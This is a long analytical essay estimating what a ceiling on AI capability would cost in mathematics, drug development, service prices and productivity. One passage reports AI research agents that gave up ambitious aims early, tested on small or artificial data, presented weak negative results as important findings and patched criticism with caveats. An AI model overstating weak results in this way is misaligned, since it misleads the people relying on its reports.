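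In October, OpenAI released over 700 proofs. By the end of that month, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them through OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the set. That total includes solutions by anyone, at any cost, so it is not comparable with Astra's two. All 68 conjectures had been open in August, so a quarter of them were solved in about three months.

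Epoch AI links to OpenAI's Lean proofs and papers for the conjectures that the release solved. It tracks only these 68, so its count doesn't indicate how many of the other proofs are correct.

Solving problems is also only part of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what to prove is often much harder than proving it. People have to understand a proof before its ideas can help them elsewhere. If deciding what to prove and understanding proofs took 40% of mathematicians' time, instant proofs would make the field only 2.5 times as fast, at least until AI took over some of the remaining work.

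### What a slightly lower ceiling would have lost

The Erdős test allows a rough comparison between GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in September 2026, and the models just behind it. On a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two problems that those models did not, so a limit on capability set just below Astra would have lost both solutions. Luck probably doesn't explain the difference, because Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and the other in all four.

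However, the older models might have succeeded with more money or more attempts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, both older than Astra, had since proved one of the ten August results in their ordinary chat interfaces. He thinks that often a result is missing only because nobody has asked a model the right question. The older models had an easier task than Astra, because by the time they proved the result everyone knew the question was worth asking. Still, a lower capability ceiling might have delayed some of Astra's results by months rather than prevented them.

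A ceiling far below the frontier would have held science back more. If the Scher agreement had limited new training to 10^24 FLOP from August 2025, laboratories probably could not have built any of the models in the Erdős test. Adamczewski and Bloom did not test any models as old as those that would have remained available. Their results show how much one step at the frontier helped, but give little idea of what people could have achieved with another year of practice on the models of 2025.

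### Research without a proof checker

In most fields, researchers have to decide for themselves which questions are good and when the evidence is strong enough to answer them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI could do this. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI, with six days to work, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions.

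The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left over half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, and the model failed in nearly all the same ways.

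Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the failures were obvious, and both papers even broke the conference's submission rules. Newer models may already do better. If engineering takes half the time of such a project, instant engineering can at most double its speed, and any further gain has to come from better judgment. A ceiling on AI capability could prevent that further gain.

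To run laboratory experiments, an AI system would also need to reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that leading systems still struggled with both, while improving fastest in mathematics, coding and working autonomously.

It can also be hard to tell how much AI contributed to a discovery. Suppose a research group has studied an enzyme for years and an AI system then helps it finish. A ceiling on AI capability would only have delayed the discovery until the group finished alone, and even the group might not know whether that would have taken a few more weeks or several more years.

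### Where a ceiling would cost most

Suppose a typical project takes ten years without AI in each of two fields. Reasoning takes up 95% of that time in one field and 20% in the other. Suppose also that existing models double the speed of reasoning and more capable models would make it ten times as fast.

| | With existing models | With more capable models | Delay from a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
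| 95% reasoning | 5.25 years | 1.45 years | 3.8 years |
| 20% reasoning | 9 years | 8.2 years | 0.8 years |

Mathematics and theoretical computer science are probably closest to the first row. Some parts of biology, where researchers have already collected more data than they can interpret, may be fairly close too. *AI in Science*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, contrasts data-rich biology with physics, where observations that contradict existing theories are rare. It also finds that AI helps more with design, as AlphaFold does by predicting the shapes of proteins, than with finding new questions.

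Particle physics is closer to the second row, because physicists have to wait for accelerators. Research on ageing is too, because the effects of a treatment can take decades to appear. A ceiling would delay these fields least, unless more capable AI would have found a way to avoid the wait. Amodei hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing, which would let researchers test a treatment without following people into old age. If AI could find such markers, then ageing research is limited partly by ideas, even though it seems to be limited by measurement.

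How much a ceiling on AI capability would slow science also depends on where it is set. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei argues that each further increase in intelligence adds less to scientific progress, because other factors become limiting. If so, a ceiling above the level of the best human scientists would slow science much less than one below it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the level of top humans, and thinks Amodei pays too little attention to systems far beyond it.

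A short delay can do more harm than a long one. Proving a theorem 3.8 years late would rarely lead to any deaths. But if a treatment like the one in the earlier example, which prevents 500,000 deaths a year, arrived 0.8 years late, 400,000 people would die whom it would have saved.

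## Which medical benefits would arrive later, and by how much?

A new drug goes through the same stages whether or not AI helped to find it. Researchers choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule in cells and animals, then in people through three phases of clinical trials. Finally, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the company may sell it. The figures below for the three trial phases come from the FDA, as collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The times for the first and last stages are round numbers for illustration.

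| Stage | What researchers want to know | People | Time | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, cells and animals | Is this molecule worth trying in people? | None | About 5 years | Very few |
| Phase I | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | 70% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
| Phase III | Does it beat the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |
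| Review | Should doctors be able to prescribe it? | None | About a year | Most |

Sources disagree about how often drugs pass Phase III. Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to reform clinical trials, gives an average success rate of 57.8% in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). Multiplying the FDA's pass rates for the three phases gives a drug entering trials about a 6% chance of passing all three, or 13% if Teslo's Phase III figure replaces the FDA's. Teslo's own estimate of the overall success rate is about 10%.

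In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei says that a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to pass through the regulatory pipeline in the United States or Europe. If trials and review take 7.5 years and the work before them takes five, the whole path takes 12.5 years. If more capable AI halved the first five years and left the rest unchanged, the drug would arrive after 10 years, or 1.25 times as fast. A ceiling on AI capability that prevented this would delay each new drug by 2.5 years. Even if AI made discovery instant, patients would still wait 7.5 years for trials and review.

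AI could also shorten parts of the trials. Amodei expects it to predict which compounds are toxic, so that companies need fewer animal studies, and to pick doses more accurately, so that trials test fewer doses. Researchers might also replace some of the patients who receive the old treatment with a "synthetic control arm", a comparison group built from existing data. In a trial with two equal groups, replacing the whole comparison group would halve the number of people to recruit. Teslo says AI tools can already help a little by drafting regulatory documents and matching patients to trials.

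### Would better drugs have faster trials?

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. Researchers could tell sooner that a drug with a large effect works. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and Amodei argues two months should have been enough. He concluded in 2024 that a very good drug could take about a year from start to finish.

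Teslo was responding to a February 2026 interview in which, by her account, Amodei speculated that trials would take one year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, published a transcript in which he, not Amodei, supposes a year. Amodei says only that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". The one-year figure does appear in Amodei's 2024 essay, so her criticism applies to that.

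Teslo replies that a trial's chance of success depends on how good the drug is, but its speed depends on how long it takes to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the disease to run its course. A company has to do all of these even if it is nearly certain that its drug works.

Teslo's example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can test drugs for it on rats without ovaries, which lose bone much as those women do. Results in these rats predict results in humans so well that 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed. Yet she counts only two drugs left in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, companies typically have to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because few people break a bone in any given year. Such a trial costs between $500 million and $1 billion, which few investors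 will pay.

Osteoporosis is a good answer to anyone who thinks that reliable drugs automatically get quick trials. It is a weaker answer to Amodei, whose argument is about how large a drug's effect is. A drug can be almost certain to work and still work only slightly better than the old one. For a trial that compares two equal groups by counting fractures, the standard formula is

Fractures needed ≈ 42 / (ln HR)²

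The hazard ratio (HR) is the fracture rate on the new drug divided by the rate on the old treatment. To have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, a trial must record about 330 fractures if the new drug cuts fractures by 30% (HR = 0.7), but about 50 if it cuts them by 60% (HR = 0.4). With the same number of participants, a trial that takes four years for the first drug would take about nine months for the second.

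That is close to Amodei's year but would be hard to achieve. A new osteoporosis drug has to compete with drugs that already prevent many fractures, so a further 60% cut may not be possible. Bones also need time to strengthen, and nine months is too short to learn much about late side effects or whether the benefit lasts. Teslo grants that researchers can stop a trial early when a drug works overwhelmingly well, but she doesn't think this solves the general problem. Amodei's estimate seems plausible for outstanding drugs against fast-progressing illnesses but much too optimistic for slow-progressing ones.

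The chance of success can also affect how long patients wait when drugs for a disease keep failing. Suppose researchers test one candidate at a time, a failure takes four years to become clear, and a success takes 7.5 years. If 10% of candidates work, there would be an average of nine failures before the first success, and patients would wait an average of 43.5 years. If 30% work, the average wait would be about 17 years. Companies test many drugs at once, so the real difference is smaller. But when researchers must learn from each failure before choosing what to try next, as they often do with Alzheimer's disease, avoiding failures could save more time than speeding up any single trial.

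### Is intelligence what cancer research lacks?

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky (2026) argues that a shortage of intelligence isn't the main obstacle to cancer research. Javorsky, a physician, also has a stake in the debate, because she works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

She cites estimates that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020. Yet the number of new drugs approved each year has stayed flat for decades. The five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer was 20% when her father developed it in 2011, and it is now 21.9%. She doubts that superintelligence would make much difference when so much more knowledge and so many more scientists have made so little.

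Javorsky blames data, regulation and incentives instead. Researchers lack good data on how cancer develops in people, and 97% of the treatments that cure mice fail in humans. AlphaFold could learn from a database of protein shapes that biologists had built over decades, but the United States has no national collection of cancer genetics and scans. The FDA judges drugs by their average effect, under a framework that dates from 1962, so a drug that works remarkably well in 30% of patients may fail its trial. Incentives can stop a good drug even after the science is done. Researchers used AI to discover the antibiotic halicin and validated it in 2020, but patients still can't get it. Doctors save new antibiotics for infections that resist the old ones, so companies sell too little to pay for the trials.

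Javorsky's evidence about knowledge is weaker than it looks. The growth of medical literature doesn't measure how well anyone understands disease, and she herself says that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate. She also calls cancer mortality "largely flat", whereas Amodei says that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. Both could be right if she means the total number of deaths, which can stay level while the rate falls in a growing and ageing population. A 2% annual fall would halve the death rate in about 34 years, so existing methods are making slow progress and would continue to under a ceiling.

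The argument about incentives is harder to answer. A smarter AI system could design ten more antibiotics like halicin without giving any company a reason to sell them. It could help only indirectly, by making trials so much cheaper that small sales would cover their cost.

However, more capable AI might loosen the limits on data and time. It could find better targets, design experiments that give clearer answers, and identify surrogate endpoints, which are measurements a trial can use in place of the outcome that matters. Amodei considers surrogate endpoints especially important for ageing and for diseases that destroy the brain. Javorsky also wants researchers to use AI to look for them, and calls validating them "the highest-leverage technical problem in medicine". Unlike Amodei, she expects specialised tools and better data to be enough.

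The AI news site Transformer points out that Amodei's hope is circular. AI could help validate the measurements that would make trials faster, but it would have to learn from trials that run at today's speed. To show that a change in a blood test means a longer life, researchers have to treat patients, record the blood test and then wait to see how long they live. More capable AI could start with data from past trials, if companies shared it. For diseases that no drug has yet slowed, there may be nothing to learn from, so AI would probably speed up the second successful treatment more than the first.

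### What has happened to drugs designed with AI?

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis treatment. It beat Bristol Myers Squibb's rival drug Sotyktu in a direct comparison, as Gardner (2026) reported in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

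People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. The label has no agreed standard, and AI may have done anything from one step of the work to nearly all of it.

In September 2026, China's regulator conditionally approved Mprosevir, a drug for mild to moderate Covid found partly with AI, according to *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Researchers at Westlake University and its partners screened a library of 49 billion compounds with a chemical method and found more than 100 promising ones. An AI model then cut the list to nine within days, and six of those performed well in tests. The university says only three and a half years passed between finding the candidate and finishing the trials. The process was probably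 this fast largely because researchers can tell within weeks whether a Covid patient has recovered.

AI played a larger part in developing rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. In a Phase IIa trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients in China took either rentosertib, on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. Patients who took the largest single dose, once a day, gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on the placebo lost 20.3. This is encouraging, but each group had only 17 or 18 people and the margins of error overlapped. Finding out whether the drug helps patients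 live longer or stay well would require a much larger and longer trial.

AIAIAI.FYI mentions two other AI drugs that have done worse, one that its developer dropped in Phase I and one that failed in Phase IIa. Too few results exist to tell whether AI drugs succeed more often than others. The results are also weak evidence of what the newest AI systems could do, because any drug now in late trials began as a project years ago. A ceiling imposed today would let these trials continue.

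### Faster trials without more capable AI

Governments could speed up early trials by changing who has to approve them. In the United States, an ethics board and the FDA both review most drugs before anyone takes them. In Australia, an ethics committee with scientific expertise reviews most early trials, and the company only has to notify the regulator, which can still inspect the trial or stop it. Teslo reports that Australian trials get to the first patient dose about twice as fast as American ones, though her figure comes from informal interviews with industry leaders.

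If an American company needed a year to get from a finished molecule to the first dose, the Australian system would save it six months. That is a small part of 12.5 years, but researchers often take what they learn from an early trial back to the laboratory and try again. Over three rounds they would save 18 months. They would also get human data sooner, which AI needs to predict how drugs behave in people. The drawback is that fewer experts check each trial. Teslo would keep the FDA's power to step in for risky treatments such as new gene therapies.

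Surrogate endpoints could save more time in the later trials. An osteoporosis trial that measured bone density after one or two years, instead of counting fractures for three to five, would finish one to four years sooner. It would also need far fewer people, because bone density can be measured in every participant but few have a fracture. Getting regulators to accept bone density as an endpoint took 12 years. Teslo thinks this was because companies kept their trial data separate, few funders wanted to pay for a measurement that any competitor could then use, and the approval process was slow and opaque, rather than because of the science.

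Shorter trials also attract more investment, partly because companies have more years to sell a drug before its patent runs out. Teslo cites a 2015 study comparing research on blood cancers and solid tumours. The FDA relies on surrogate endpoints for about 92% of blood cancer approvals and about half of solid tumour approvals, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. If the same were true of osteoporosis, cutting two years from its trials would raise investment by about 15% to 50%.

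But a surrogate endpoint can mislead doctors. In a 1990 trial, sodium fluoride made patients' spines much denser without significantly reducing spinal fractures, and those patients had more fractures elsewhere. Javorsky would let drugs onto the market on weaker initial evidence, but require stricter follow-up trials and quickly withdraw drugs that fail them. She admits that enforcement of such rules is currently weak.

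Large collections of human data could help researchers choose better targets and patients. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Javorsky praises UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about two decades with detailed scans and blood measurements. She says researchers have applied ordinary machine learning to its data to predict Alzheimer's disease ten years earlier. A trial that used such predictions to recruit people twice as likely to fall ill would collect the cases it needs in about half the time.

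UK Biobank took decades to become this useful. A similar project started by a government in 2027 to make up for a ceiling on AI would have few long-term results before the 2040s. Pooling records that hospitals and companies already hold would help sooner. Money need not be the obstacle. Javorsky compares the $7.2 billion budget of the US National Cancer Institute with the $540 billion that private investors planned to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. One percent of that spending would equal three quarters of the institute's budget, although the ceiling wouldn't by itself move any money into medicine.

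### The delay for different diseases

The table estimates how much later a new treatment would arrive under a long ceiling. The low end of each range assumes that more capable AI would have sped up only discovery. The high end assumes that it would also have spared researchers one failed round of trials and shortened the final trial.

| Disease | Faster discovery (years) | One failure avoided (years) | Shorter final trial (years) | Total delay |
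|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic-resistant infections | 0 | 0 | 0 | About 0 |
| New viral infections | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 to 3 years |
| Cancer | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 to 5.5 years |
| Osteoporosis | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 to 3 years |
| Alzheimer's disease | 2.5 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 to 10.5 years |

These are rough guesses, but they follow from the evidence above. The estimated delay for antibiotics is zero because companies already struggle to sell the ones that work. The estimated delay in discovering osteoporosis drugs is also zero because researchers already have a good way to find them and lack only affordable trials. A failed Alzheimer's trial delays progress by five years because researchers often need to follow patients for that long to see any difference. Treatments for ageing could be delayed even longer because their effects appear more slowly.

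The delay to a treatment can't be longer than the delay to the AI that would have helped find it, so a one-year pause would delay even an Alzheimer's drug by at most about a year. The table also leaves out the chance that more capable AI wouldn't help.

Other routes could remove much of the delay for osteoporosis, because trials that use bone density could save the same three years without better AI. Other routes would remove less of the delay for Alzheimer's disease, because nobody yet knows which measurement to trust. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. If the delayed treatments would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a delay of 2.5 to 5.5 years would lead to 2.5 to 5.5 million more deaths, before subtracting any that faster trials and better data could prevent.

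## Would services cost more?

A ceiling on AI capability could make services such as bookkeeping, translation and legal advice more expensive in two ways. It would limit which tasks AI can do, so people would have to do the rest. If it also restricted chips or research, the price of using AI for tasks it can already do would fall more slowly.

Suppose a service costs $100 when people do all the work, and AI can do 30% of that work at a tenth of the cost. People still do $70 worth of work and AI does the rest for $3, so the price falls to $73. If a ceiling holds AI's share at 15%, the price is $86.50, about 18% higher. If the ceiling leaves the share at 30% but doubles the price of AI, the service costs only $76. In general,

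Price = $100 × (1 − s + s × c)

where s is the share of the work that AI does, and c is AI's cost as a fraction of what people would charge for the same work.

Restricting which tasks AI can do usually raises the price of a service more than making AI more expensive does, because AI is a small part of the bill. In the example, AI would have to become 5.5 times as expensive to raise the price as much as halving its share of the tasks does. Even free AI would only cut the price from $73 to $70.

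The price of AI matters more when AI does nearly all the work. An app that interprets phone calls uses no human labour on each call, so doubling the price of AI could nearly double the price of the app. The price also matters when AI costs about as much as a person. In a country where people would do the whole $100 job for $10, AI at the same price would save nothing.

The two effects also overlap, because companies won't give AI a task until AI costs less than a person. Suppose AI can do a task but costs five times as much as a person. Researchers have published rates of decline in AI prices that include 13-fold a year and 40% a year. AI would become the cheaper choice in about eight months at the first rate and in just over three years at the second.

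Price doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, at least for software. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked how METR's time horizon would have grown if companies had capped spending on each task at a set fraction of the human cost. With caps between a quarter and a thirty-second of that cost, it would have grown just as fast. Models complete few of the longest tasks, and those are probably the cheap ones, but when models can do a task, they usually do it for much less than a person would charge.

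### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text a few letters long. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when it came out in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 did better than GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions and cost 12 cents per million tokens. Epoch AI estimated from comparisons like this that the price of matching GPT-4 on those questions fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and levels of performance, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, though the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

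A price per token can exaggerate the saving, because newer models often write many more tokens to answer a question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the cost of running a whole test in *The Price of Progress*. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On the science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

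In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Roodman and his Epoch AI colleague Luke Emberson also measure the cost of answers, and find that it has fallen 13-fold each year since 2023 across five tests of mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats one of their examples, in which a 75% score on the science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents in mid-2026.

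All of these estimates track the lowest price of reaching a given score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole market instead, using 21,024 list prices and a capability scale built from many benchmarks. At constant capability, the list price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, though the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 59%. It did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports similar rates over a longer period. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones.

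The price of a completed task matters most to a customer, but nobody has measured it well across the market. Zhu published a result in August 2026 but withdrew it in November. The data on how many tokens each model uses per task came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so they couldn't show whether the price had risen or fallen.

Businesses also don't always pay list prices or choose the same models. According to spending data reported by Fortune (2026), the average price American businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents by September. In the last month of that period, frontier models' share of use dropped from 53% to 45%, so part of the saving probably came from choosing weaker models.

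### Would AI keep getting cheaper under a ceiling?

When Zhu followed the same models from month to month, their list prices fell by only 7% a year. Nearly all of the 40% fall came from new models that were more capable than old ones at about the same price. A ceiling that stopped new models could therefore prevent most of this fall. Developers might still release small, cheap models below the limit, but a research ban would prohibit many of the methods used to make them.

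Gundlach and colleagues divide the causes differently, attributing about a threefold yearly fall in cost to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. If a research ban removed all of the algorithms' contribution, the cost of reaching a given score would still fall between 1.7-fold and 3.3-fold a year. But competition can't keep cutting profit margins forever, so later falls would probably be smaller.

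Prices also fall fastest when an ability is new. *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, in Hindustan Times, reports that in Emberson and Roodman's data the cost of an ability falls by about 66% a quarter at first but by 32% a quarter after two years. If a ceiling lasted for many years, every ability would be old, so the slower rate would be the relevant one. That rate still cuts the cost nearly fivefold a year, but it was measured while laboratories were free to do research, so prices would probably fall more slowly under a research ban.

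A ceiling could make AI cheaper at first. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI. If laboratories stopped their largest training runs and chip factories kept working, companies could use the spare chips to serve customers.

### Why savings may not reach customers

Customers would pay $73 only if competition made companies pass on the whole saving. In a simple textbook model, a company with no competitors passes on half. It would cut its price by $13.50 when AI saves it $27, and by $6.75 when a ceiling reduces the saving to $13.50. The ceiling would therefore cost customers $6.75 and the company's owners about as much in profit. Society loses both, so an estimate of the gross cost should include the lost profit as well as the higher price.

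Custom and law can also keep prices up. A law firm that charges by the hour has little reason to finish sooner unless its rivals do, and where rules require a professional's signature, clients still have to pay the professional. Competition among AI companies lowers what the law firm pays for AI, but its clients pay less only if the firm cuts its own prices. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

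Some of the extra $13.50 that customers pay under a ceiling is income for the people who keep doing the work. Whether society loses the full amount depends on what those people would have done otherwise. If they would soon have found equally useful work, society loses that work, but it loses much less if they would have been unemployed for years.

### What has AI changed so far?

Programmers were among the first to adopt AI, and software projects leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, before most people had such tools. Developers who adopted the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits, which are saved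 batches of changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, which are finished versions for others to use. App stores received more new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise.

People still have to review the code and decide what to publish, and Demirer and colleagues find that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution at 0.25, which is close to 0, the value at which one cannot replace the other at all.

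This could mean that a ceiling would prevent large gains or very small ones. More capable models might write code that needs less checking, and a ceiling would prevent that gain. But companies might learn to review and publish faster with the models they already have, and a ceiling wouldn't stop that. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

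There is less evidence of gains from AI in other industries. McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. Some of those firms may have gained more than before, which the share wouldn't show, and firms that passed their savings on to customers would see no rise in profit. The flat share therefore suggests that AI hasn't transformed most businesses, but it is weaker evidence that customers have gained nothing.

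Current models also can't be trusted with many whole jobs. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. While a ceiling kept models at that level, people would still have to check and finish such work, unless better software around the models closed the gap.

### How large could the gains be?

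The formula for the price of a service also roughly applies to a whole economy. The saving is the share of all work that AI does, multiplied by the fraction of that work's cost that AI saves. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect 4.6% of the work in the American economy within ten years and cut its cost by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of only 0.66% over the decade. His estimate relied on experiments with early chatbots, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

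Later estimates are higher but still far apart. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in 2025 that AI would raise productivity and output by 1.5% by 2035. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) suggests that the models of that time could add 1.8 percentage points to American productivity growth every year for a decade, or almost 20% in total. Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. This method leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the work, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high estimate because it sells Claude, so the true figure is probably well below 20%.

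Acemoglu and Anthropic both based their estimates on AI roughly as capable as it was at the time, so they mostly estimated gains that would remain under a ceiling. To estimate the gains a ceiling would prevent, an analyst has to guess how many more tasks better models would take over. If better models doubled AI's share of the work, with the same saving on each task, the ceiling would cost about 0.66% of output on Acemoglu's figures and almost 20% on Anthropic's.

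Measures of output miss much of what people get from cheap or free services. Economists call the missing part consumer surplus, the difference between what users would pay for a service and what they do pay. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, or about $97 billion a year for 82 million users. The main AI companies earned about $7 billion from these tools in the United States in 2024.

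The $97 billion estimate could be too high, because people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. It also measures the value of models people already had, which most proposals would let them keep. A ceiling would remove only the further surplus from better models. If those models would have been worth another $20 a month to each user, the loss would be about $20 billion a year in the United States alone.

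### Does slow adoption make a ceiling cheaper?

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades because adoption is the slow step. It separates inventing a technology from turning it into useful products (innovation) and from the spread of those products (diffusion). In an example from Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. A ceiling stops invention but allows innovation and diffusion to continue.

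Suppose that in the $100 service, companies use AI for 6% of the work now and raise that share by three percentage points a year, regardless of how capable the models are. A ceiling limits AI to 15% of the work.

| Year | Price without a ceiling | Price with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $94.60 | $94.60 |
| 3 | $86.50 | $86.50 |
| 5 | $81.10 | $86.50 |
| 8 | $73.00 | $86.50 |

The ceiling costs customers nothing for the first three years, because companies haven't yet made full use of existing models. After that, the gap between the price with the ceiling and the price without it grows by $2.70 a year. A three-year pause would never raise the price if better models were ready as soon as it ended.

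Radiology suggests that adoption can be very slow. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses over 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect. The AI may still have helped patients, for instance if faster readings let doctors order more scans. But it didn't replace the radiologists, whose salaries are still part of the price.

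The weak point in this argument is its assumption that companies will adopt AI at the same speed however capable it becomes. Companies have to redesign their work around a tool that makes frequent mistakes. A system that could use ordinary software and take instructions like a new employee would need much less redesign, so more companies might adopt it at once. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also points out that a slow start doesn't imply that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect a short pause to sacrifice few benefits in most services, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of a twenty-year ceiling.

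### Who would pay most?

People who already go without a service may lose the most. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans got no help or too little with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. If better AI isn't available, someone facing eviction without a lawyer will often get no advice at all.

Most proposals would let such people keep using the chatbots of 2026. But a tenant usually can't catch a chatbot's mistakes the way a lawyer can. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice in one case in 20, and a better one in one case in 500. The better model would save a lawyer some checking, but for a tenant without a lawyer, it could make advice good enough to follow when it would otherwise be too risky. Laws that let only licensed professionals give some kinds of advice would block part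 of this benefit with or without a ceiling.

People in poorer countries would lose more from a slower fall in AI prices. Where a professional charges a tenth as much as in a rich country, AI has to become ten times cheaper to offer the same proportional saving. That takes about 11 months if prices fall 13-fold a year and four and a half years if they fall by 40% a year. According to Hindustan Times, cheap AI doesn't raise productivity by itself, because countries also need skilled people, infrastructure and institutions that can use it. Some of the poorest places lack these, so they would lose little at first.

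Estimates in money can understate these losses. Suppose 1,000 people would buy the service at $73 but only 900 would at $86.50. The 900 each pay $13.50 more, or $12,150 in total. The other 100 go without. The most they would have paid is between $73 and $86.50, so they lose an average of about $6.75 each in consumer surplus, or about $675 in total. If those 100 people needed a lawyer to keep their homes and couldn't afford more, $675 is a very poor measure of what they lost.

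## Can specialised AI and existing models deliver the same benefits?

Patients need treatments that work and tenants need advice they can trust, whether or not these come from general-purpose AI. Under a ceiling, they might get them from a specialised system, or from an existing model that people have learned to use better. The best-known success of specialised AI is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

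A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein can do. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take a doctoral student years. In 2021, DeepMind released predicted shapes for nearly every human protein at once. Transformer attributes this success to three conditions. Biologists had spent decades depositing measured shapes, in a standard format, in a public collection called the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind knew exactly what the system should produce, a position in space for each part of the chain. And biologists already had ways to check the answers.

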